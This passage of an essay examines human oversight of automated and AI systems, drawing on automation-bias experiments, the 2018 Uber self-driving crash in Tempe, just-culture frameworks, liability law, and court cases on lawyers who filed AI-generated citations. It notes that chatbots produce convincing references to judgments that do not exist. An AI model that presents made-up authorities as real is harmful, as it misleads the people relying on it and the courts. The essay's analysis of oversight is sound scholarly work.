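The calculation assumes that Anna takes no breaks, that her attention never fades, and that every check takes exactly 12 minutes, all of which make the result look better than it would be in practice. It also assumes that she catches nothing in the files she doesn't check. She could instead spend two minutes on every file. That would catch more errors than random full checks if a two-minute look caught more than 15 per cent of errors, but it would have to catch more than 45 per cent to do better than checking the risky files.

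When Anna checks at random, about nine of the day's 12 errors get through only because the department didn't allow enough time. Another 1.2 would get past even six officers. The department can fairly complain about her only if she catches fewer than the remaining 1.8.

The department can ask more of Anna when risky files have visible warning signs and she knows about them. If it has told her which files are risky and she still picks files at random, she misses between three and four errors a day that she could have caught. If only the vendor knows that the software confuses people with common names, 15 per cent is still the right standard for Anna, and the vendor should explain why it didn't disclose the problem.

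The most effective plan requires Anna to approve 200 files unread so that she can check 40 risky ones properly. To anyone who audited one of those 200, her work would look like Ben's, even though she had caught three times as many errors as she would have by choosing files at random. She would be wise to get the plan approved in writing. A sensible manager would approve it or, better, stop asking her to sign for files she hasn't read.

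The 45 per cent is an average: Anna will catch nine in ten errors in risky files and none in the others. A family that lost its income through an error in a risky file has reason to ask why she missed it, but if the error was in another file, the question is for whoever set the quota.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt the calculation's assumption that Anna judges a file on its merits once she opens it. Green distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it.

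*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. A radiologist who works with a real product for months may learn its weaknesses, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to hospitals.

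General training in AI does not reliably stop people from following an algorithm's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians with such training diagnosed cases with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only correct recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Part of that gap comes from the loss of good advice, and without a third group working without AI, the trial can't separate this from the effect of the bad advice.

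*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to the situation of an operator whose system begins to fail. In the study, 48 physicians used an AI to help them classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy fell in steps, from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, and finally zero. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

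The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent of them mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a technique called *cognitive forcing* that is supposed to keep people thinking for themselves. But in the last ten recordings this group scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so some of these physicians had evidently reached the right answer and then changed it after seeing the AI's wrong one.

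The study has obvious limits. More than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, the participants had little information about each patient, and few real systems fall to zero accuracy within 40 cases. The final score of 58 per cent is also better than it looks, because every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the score is the share of wrong recommendations that the physicians rejected. They caught many individual errors without noticing that the system had failed, which suggests that a hospital should not rely on its doctors to report a failing system.

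Other research did find that the order of events matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The two findings concern different tasks, so it would be premature to tell operators that judging first will protect them, or to blame an operator who didn't judge first.

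People can also fail to learn from results that contradict the machine. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. In one experiment the medicine worked moderately well for both groups, and in the other it worked for neither. The physicians saw enough outcomes to discover the mistake, but they kept trusting the classification. Long reliance may make this worse. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own experiments that people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors.

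Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer, and some of it is just as discouraging. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

### Evidence that people do catch errors

The best-known counterexample comes from child-protection staff in Allegheny County. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Green, who doubts human oversight in general, accepts that these staff could override many of the errors.

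The five conditions help explain why. Call screeners could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records. Judging such reports was also their ordinary job, and the county had told them that the decision was theirs. Staff who see only a score and a button would probably not do as well.

Specialists sometimes resist bad advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though on average they trusted them less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI overall, and more on its correct advice than its incorrect advice. The dermatologists were classifying images within their own specialty, while the nurses worked from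 short written descriptions.

Automation bias is real, but its strength depends heavily on the job. So an employer can't cite Allegheny to show that its own staff could have caught an error, and an operator can't cite the mammogram study to show that nobody could.

### What an average can show about one operator

A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without it, so automation bias is not necessarily the cause. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see the AI's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent). When the AI ran in the background and they could not see its suggestion, they still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Even if it was real, most of the shared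 mistakes would have happened without the AI, presumably because the cases were hard for both doctors and software.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Even in the mammogram study, the very experienced radiologists rated almost half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, so the result doesn't show that a particular radiologist was unable to rate them correctly.

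Evidence of what people did doesn't settle what they could have done. The physicians who abandoned a correct answer about a heart sound had the information and skill to keep it. In one sense, then, they could have caught the error, and a strict critic would say they should have. But a standard for a job has to be one that competent people can meet by trying. If most trained people give way to a machine's confident answer even when they make an effort, an employer has no good reason to rely on them to resist it, though this does not excuse someone who made no effort.

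Average results are most useful for judging how strongly a missed error suggests that the operator was careless. Suppose that careless officers miss a certain kind of error every time. If diligent officers miss it 80 per cent of the time, a miss is only 1.25 times as likely from a careless officer as from a diligent one, which is hardly evidence of carelessness. If they miss it 10 per cent of the time, a miss is ten times as likely from a careless officer, and a manager has good reason to look further.

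A manager can learn little from a single bad day. An officer who checks 40 files at random and does everything right will still miss all 12 of the day's errors about one day in seven. The manager needs weeks of results to distinguish her from an officer who isn't checking.

The most direct evidence would come from errors that the employer plants. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they caught them. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes that any company relying on human review plant known errors and measure how often reviewers find them. The results would reflect the operator's own workload and screen, which no laboratory can reproduce. The planted errors must resemble real ones. If the department plants only mismatched payslips, Anna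 could score well and still miss every record that belongs to someone else.

Some professional rules don't consider whether the person could have caught the error. The American Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that physicians using AI "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the policy and asks whether doctors can still check what AI tells them. The policy is defensible as a rule about who must answer to the patient, but as a rule about blame it fails to distinguish errors that almost every doctor would catch from errors that almost every doctor would miss.

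### When the system is better than its reviewer

When the system is more accurate than the person checking it, her interventions can make the results worse. This happened in the first part of the heart-sound study, where the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the physicians using it were right 81 per cent. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. An employer should choose between these standards before it blames anyone for failing to meet them.

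Suppose the benefits software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and an officer's quick judgment is wrong in 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, she will disagree with the software in 14 per cent of cases. She is right in 4.5 per cent of cases and the software is right in the other 9.5 per cent, so when she disagrees, she is right only about a third of the time. If she overrode the software whenever she disagreed, she would double the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

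In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians were usually wrong when they overruled an AI. They diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these and were right 96 per cent of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 32 per cent of the time. Even the professors of otology were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

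The clinicians' scepticism still had some value. The AI must have been wrong in at least 49 of the disagreements, and the clinicians ended up with the right answer in 33 of those. But the same scepticism led them to reject correct advice as many as 71 times. A detection rate doesn't count those rejections, so nobody should judge an operator by it alone.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out the argument, made by critics of human review, that a reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm only adds noise. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal supervision by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Sampling suits a system that is usually right, because a few experts can take their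 time over each case. But it finds mistakes only after they have happened, and the EDPS warns that people outside the sample may never learn that the system was wrong about them.

An officer who is less accurate than the system can still be useful if she has information it lacks. If a claimant telephones to say that her employer closed in March, and the software didn't have that information, the officer should act on it however good the software's record is. The same applies if a payslip plainly contradicts the summary. But if she has only a vague feeling that a recommendation is wrong, it is reasonable to defer to software that is usually right, and she has not been careless merely because the recommendation turns out to be wrong.

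## Judging what the operator did

Deferring to reliable software can be reasonable, but approving its output without looking at the screen is usually careless. An investigator needs a procedure for judging conduct between these two, preferably one written before the accident. Airlines and hospitals have one called *just culture*.

### Error, risky habit or recklessness

Aviation authorities depend on pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes. If staff expect punishment for every mistake, they stop reporting, and the airline may learn of a hazard only from a crash. But a promise never to punish anyone would also protect a drunk pilot. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents therefore protects staff whose actions were "commensurate with their experience and training", but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

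The British psychologist James Reason turned this idea into a series of questions in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The investigator first asks whether the person intended the harm, which would make it sabotage. If not, the investigator asks whether the person knowingly broke a safety rule and, if so, whether the rule was available, intelligible, correct and workable. If nobody could follow the rule while doing the job, the problem is mainly the rule. The investigator also asks whether a comparable colleague would have done the same.

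David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, adapted just culture for American hospitals and sorted conduct into three categories, regardless of how much harm it caused. An *error* is an unintended slip or mistake, and the employer should console the person and fix whatever made the error likely. *At-risk behaviour* is a choice that increases risk, made by someone who doesn't see the risk or believes it is justified, and the employer should coach them. *Reckless behaviour* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the employer should discipline the person.

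In the benefits department, Anna made an error at most. An officer who stops reading payslips because they have matched the summary for six months has slipped into at-risk behaviour. Ben and Carl, who knew they were watching football instead of reading files, were probably reckless.

### The substitution test

Reason took the *substitution test* from Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors. The investigator imagines replacing the operator with someone of similar qualifications and experience, and asks whether that person would probably have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, blaming the operator will mainly hide problems in the organisation. Reason also suggests asking the operator's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

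The substitution test compares the operator with real colleagues instead of an ideal one who never tires. But those colleagues may all have picked up the same bad habit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which found a "normalization of deviance" that obscured safety concerns. The paper also describes a "drift towards failure", in which organisations neglect maintenance and stop following procedures that seem unnecessary. If everyone in the benefits office has stopped looking at payslips, the test excuses the whole office, including Carl.

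The test is still useful if investigators treat the result as evidence about the organisation and not as proof that the conduct was acceptable. When a whole workforce breaks a rule, its managers either knew or weren't checking. The investigator should also ask whether this operator realised that the habit was dangerous, and how hard it would have been for her to follow the rule. A new employee who learned the habit from her trainer deserves little blame, but a veteran who knew it was dangerous and could have read the payslip in five seconds deserves more.

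### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a Volvo SUV, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only occupant was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

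| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, and assumed she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
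| 1.2 | Returned to "bicycle", found it could no longer steer around her, and held back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel |

Every time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

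The delay at 1.2 seconds was also part of the design. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely, not just to make it less severe.

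The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, which left Uber relying on Vasquez. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

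### What Vasquez was looking at

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's eyes. According to the NTSB, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, or more than ten minutes. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, during which the car travelled more than 300 feet.

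Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that she was watching it on her personal phone. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), disputed this in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors. They said that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed, and that her personal phone was on the passenger seat. They argued that the phone by her knee was her work phone, which Uber required her to monitor constantly for messages from headquarters. They said the two phones' cases, one black and one gold, were easy to tell apart in the video.

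The lawyers' account differs from what Vasquez told the NTSB. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such use. But a wrong statement after a fatal crash doesn't establish which phone she was looking at, and no jury decided the question.

### Applying the steps to Vasquez

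Nobody suggests that Vasquez meant to hurt anyone, so the question is whether Vasquez followed the rules. Uber banned phone use in its test cars and could fire operators who broke the ban. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in the garage that showed a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Vasquez had also completed at least three weeks of training, which included scenarios with jaywalking pedestrians.

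She therefore knew the rule. Whether she could follow it depends on her disputed phone use. Operators could easily do the job without watching television, but if Uber required her to follow a constant stream of messages on a phone while watching the road, she could not fully obey both instructions. An investigator could check this by comparing the times of the messages with the times she glanced away from the road.

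The substitution test is harder to apply. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Tempe alone had 254 operators, but managers rarely checked the videos, so more operators may have broken the rule without being caught. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), Uber manager Robbie Miller warned colleagues five days before the crash that operators often did not pay attention and that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal.

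Wired spoke to two of the dismissed operators. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the "It Can Wait" poster, photographed a plane's trail. Adam Caplinger took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. Managers then showed him a video in which he kept typing while the car was moving, which he didn't remember doing. Both men said they would not have taken the photos if a second person had been in the car.

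The result of the test depends on how the investigator describes the act. Many operators would probably have looked away from the road at some point on a quiet night. Fewer would have watched a television show for the whole trip, and neither Beltran's photo nor Caplinger's is comparable to that. An investigator who describes the act too generally will excuse nearly everyone, while one who includes every detail will find that nobody else would have done the same. The description should include whatever made the act dangerous, which here is repeatedly looking away for several seconds at a time at 44 mph.

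If Vasquez was watching the show, her conduct was reckless or very close to it. She had driven the route 73 times, and those uneventful trips may have made the risk feel small, but she had been told otherwise through the rule, the poster and the training. If she was reading work messages, doing so was at-risk behaviour that her employer had encouraged, and coaching would have been the right response if anyone had noticed it earlier.

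### Uber's safety management

Uber had many chances to notice how Vasquez was doing her job. The NTSB found that the company's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing. Vasquez's supervisor did not report having reviewed any video of her, and the company gave her a performance award in late 2017.

About five months before the crash, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. The second operator had logged events on a laptop, and Uber said that a new tablet made this simple enough for one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard, since the second person could spot hazards and reminded the first of her responsibilities. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators per car (Fortune, 2019). One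 of the operators' trainers told Wired that the training staff were "very uneasy", and Miller's email had urged Uber to put the second operator back.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency states that it does not assign fault or blame, though news reports tend to treat "probable cause" as a verdict.

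### What an attentive driver could have done

An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg. The NTSB allowed for a bend in the road, where even a careful driver might not have looked in her direction. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 243 feet away, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. This estimate is slightly cautious because the car needed only about 70 feet to stop, so braking two and a half seconds after the bend would still have been enough.

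These figures are for a driver already watching the road. Operators of self-driving cars often aren't, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". In a critique, Visual Expert argues that the agency contradicted itself by describing how poorly people supervise automation and then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash.

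The contradiction is smaller than the critique suggests, because complacency better explains why an operator's mind wanders than why she watches a television show. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a typical operator driving alone at night would miss one such pedestrian in five, and an operator watching a show would miss four in five. Most of the danger to Herzberg that night would then have come from the show. But every car with a lone operator would have carried the one-in-five risk on every shift, and only Uber could have reduced it, by restoring the second operator or monitoring attention. If Vasquez had merely been daydreaming, she would have deserved little blame for the same death.

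After the crash, Uber put two people in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. These changes are strong evidence that Uber could have done more to keep Vasquez attentive, though they don't show what she was thinking.

### Why only Vasquez faced charges

The crash happened in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber. Because of this conflict of interest, they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, replied in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk (2019) gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night".

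Prosecutors may have had the following reasons, though they never cited them. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars with a person inside, and switching off Volvo's emergency braking did not breach any federal safety standard. Prosecutors may also have doubted they could prove that any particular manager had a guilty state of mind.

Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County with only Vasquez left to consider. In September 2020 the county charged her with negligent homicide. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates objected to holding only her accountable, and not her employer or the carmaker as well.

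On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The court left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour.

In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death by failing to notice a serious risk. Endangerment means knowingly disregarding such a risk to another person, whether or not anyone dies. Vasquez's plea to endangerment therefore made her guilty of taking a risk, not of causing Herzberg's death. This resembles the distinction between blame for neglect and blame for harm, although the plea probably had more to do with bargaining than with that distinction.

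### The case for and against prosecuting her

The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. If Vasquez was watching a show, this is a strong argument, because she knew the rule, could easily have followed it, and repeatedly endangered strangers who, like Herzberg, had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. A driver in an ordinary car who killed someone while watching television could expect charges, and an operator who is paid to be the last safeguard shouldn't be held to a lower standard.

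Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes him saying "it was not a question of if but when". A conviction does little to prevent the next crash if the next operator works alone under the same conditions. Prosecutions can also discourage people from reporting mistakes, which is the main worry behind just culture. Uber had already given its staff a reason not to report mistakes when it dismissed Caplinger, who had reported himself.

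The arguments against prosecution are better reasons for investigating Uber than for excusing Vasquez. If the prosecution's account is right, a charge of endangerment was fair, and probation was a reasonable sentence given how much Uber had done to make the crash likely. If the defence's account is right, she should not have faced a criminal charge. Either way, the public deserved an explanation of why Uber, which had removed the other safeguards, was not charged. In the Air France case, by contrast, the companies were eventually tried.

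### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that people draw the line between an honest mistake and recklessness, rather than investigators finding a clear line that already exists. Where people draw it depends on their position and interests, so he thinks the more important question is who gets to draw it.

In the Tempe case, several people decided who was to blame and for what. Uber's managers dismissed some operators for using phones and retrained others. Gizmodo's *Uber Driver in Fatal Tempe Crash May Have Been Watching The Voice* (2018) reported that the police called the crash "entirely avoidable". A prosecutor in another county decided, without giving reasons, that Uber was not criminally liable. None of these people had to sit alone in the car at night, and Uber had a financial interest in who was blamed.

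Dekker's objection is a good reason to decide in advance who will judge operators, to include people who know the work, and to exclude managers whose own choices are in question. A benefits department could use a panel that includes an officer from another office and no one who helped set the caseload. The panel should publish its reasons, which Polk's office did not do.

But that doesn't make every line equally good. If Carl's colleagues, his managers, the claimants and an outside judge all looked at the payslip, they would probably agree that he should have looked at it too. Dekker's point matters most in cases like Vasquez's, where the facts are disputed and the employer helped create the danger.

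### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers who file court documents citing cases invented by AI have much less excuse. A chatbot asked for legal authorities may produce convincing references to judgments that don't exist. The High Court of England and Wales considered two such incidents together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025).

In one case, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included fake citations. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and it referred both lawyers to their regulators.

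These lawyers do badly on the just culture questions even if they never meant to mislead anyone. The rule was well known and easy to follow, since anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists, whereas Anna would have needed 12 minutes for a check and had two. Lawyers also usually choose whether to use a chatbot, and can refuse to sign a document they haven't checked. By 2025 courts in several countries had dealt with many similar filings, so a lawyer might argue that plenty of colleagues do the same. That argument shows the weakness of the substitution test, since a habit can be careless even when it is common.

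The court decided that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about those who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. It seems right that her inexperience affected the penalty but not the finding that she had failed in her duty.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking them either. The judge did not sanction their firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse.

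### Conduct that bad conditions don't excuse

Some conduct by an operator stays blameworthy even if the oversight could never have worked:

- recording a check that she knows did not take place
- ignoring a plain warning, such as Carl's payslip or a call from a claimant who says the software has the wrong person
- hiding an error after discovering it, or lying to a court, an investigator or the person it harmed
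- disabling a safeguard, for example by covering a camera that monitors attention
- using her discretion to favour friends or to punish a group she dislikes
- coming to work drunk.

An operator can avoid all of these regardless of her caseload, and several of them make the problem worse by hiding it from people who could fix it.

However, if the department's software has a single "approve" button and automatically adds the words "fully reviewed", the department is mainly responsible for the false record. Anna is more to blame if she enters a time for a check she never made, and less so if her manager told her to. Similarly, a warning is plain only if an operator could tell it apart from the others, so someone who dismisses the one real alert in a day of 300 false ones has not ignored a plain warning.

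### Signs of hindsight

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged in advance, 24 per cent said yes, while 57 per cent of those who learned that a flood had since occurred said the city should have paid. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

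The severity of the harm distorts judgments too. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, anaesthetists reviewed cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. They rated the care appropriate less often when the injury was permanent, by 31 percentage points.

Hindsight can affect an inquiry when the people testing what the operator could have seen already know where to look. Four days after the Tempe crash, a police officer driving towards the site reported seeing a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and expected someone to be there. The dashcam video, by contrast, can make Herzberg seem harder to see than she was. She appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but the NTSB found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests.

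Investigators should also be suspicious if an employer objects to a habit only after it has caused harm. Uber rewarded Vasquez's performance, apparently without watching how she worked. Another warning sign is a report that includes the one clue that mattered but omits the hundreds of similar ones that didn't. In Anna's case, a report might note that the claimant had a common name without mentioning that forty other claimants that day did too.

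Warning reviewers to avoid hindsight may not work, so hiding the outcome from them is safer. The department could put Anna's file, with the error still in it, into an ordinary day's work for ten officers from another office who don't know what happened. If nine of them approve it after two minutes, her approval is weak evidence of carelessness. This would make the substitution test a real experiment instead of a thought experiment, although it would miss a bad habit that both offices share.

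Hindsight can be just as unfair to managers, because removing the second operator looks like an obvious mistake now that someone has died. But Miller's email shows that at least one Uber manager wanted the second operator back before the crash.

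## Dividing liability among operator, employer and vendor

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, but less than two weeks after the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum.

Civil law decides who pays the victim separately from who ultimately bears the loss. Suppose a benefits department's wrong decision costs a family $10,000. A court can order the department to pay all of it, and a different rule determines whether the department may recover any of the money from the officer involved. The family can receive the full $10,000 even if the officer pays nothing, so reducing an operator's liability doesn't have to reduce the victim's compensation.

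### Negligence

Most civil claims over accidents rest on *negligence*. The victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them damage as a result. Courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person doing the same thing, someone competent but not exceptional, and make little allowance for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. A court can therefore find an operator negligent for a mistake she made because she was new to the job, even if she tried her best and deserves no blame.

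The reasonable person faces the same circumstances as the defendant. Nobody could have done Anna's check in two minutes, so she was not negligent. Ben was careless but owes the family in his case nothing, because his carelessness didn't cause its loss. Carl's carelessness did cause the loss in his case. If the family sued him personally and won, he would have to pay, and he would bear the loss himself unless someone else had to reimburse him.

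The department can be negligent in its own right. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Six officers would catch nine more errors a day than one officer checking files at random. If the five extra officers cost $300 a day each, the department would spend $1,500 a day, or about $167 for each additional error caught. A family that wrongly loses a month's income loses far more than that, so the department was negligent by Hand's test.

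A court might never reach that calculation, because a benefits agency may owe claimants no duty of care. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, a case from the late 1980s, the English Court of Appeal held that an officer who had refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, because he could appeal against the decision. An appeal can restore a family's payments, but it won't compensate them if they lose their home while they wait.

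### Vicarious liability and indemnity

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Carl's family would normally sue the department, because it has the money to pay. Whether the department can then recover that money from Carl depends on the country.

A harsh example is the English case *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), in which a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the son had broken a duty in his employment contract to take care, and had to repay the whole sum. British insurers later agreed informally not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, but the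 legal right to sue remained.

*Indemnity* is a duty to reimburse someone else for a loss. It usually doesn't affect the victim's claim, but shifts the cost to another party afterwards. A department might make its software vendor promise to cover claims caused by errors in the software. A vendor with more bargaining power might demand that the department indemnify it instead, or cap its own liability at the contract price. An employer can also promise to indemnify its staff, and an operator who has to sign off on 240 files a day would benefit from having that promise in writing.

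### Comparative fault and product liability

*Comparative fault* divides responsibility for damage among the parties by percentage. Suppose a court assigns 70 per cent of a $10,000 loss to the department and 30 per cent to a vendor that has gone bankrupt. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full $10,000 from the department, which must then try to recover $3,000 from the vendor. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share, so the victim gets $7,000 from the department and bears the rest of the loss.

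*Product liability* makes a manufacturer or seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product, in many places without proof of carelessness. The company usually bears the loss and can spread it across its customers by raising prices. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out two tests that Florida's courts use for defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

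Product liability helps people injured by a car or a medical device more than it helps benefit claimants. It generally covers death, injury and property damage, but not a family's loss of income alone. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product, although it does under new EU rules.

### How Germany and France limit an employee's share

German labour courts developed a form of tempered liability long before Green proposed his. If an employee causes damage at work through slight negligence, the employer bears the whole loss. For ordinary negligence, the two share it. For gross negligence, the employee usually bears all or most of it, and for deliberate harm, all of it. When they divide a loss, the courts consider how risky the work was, how large the loss is, whether the employer could have insured against it, and the employee's pay and position. They reason that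 an employer organises the work and profits from it, so it should carry some of the risk of ordinary mistakes. Since 1994 the Federal Labour Court has applied these rules to all work done for the employer, not only to dangerous jobs.

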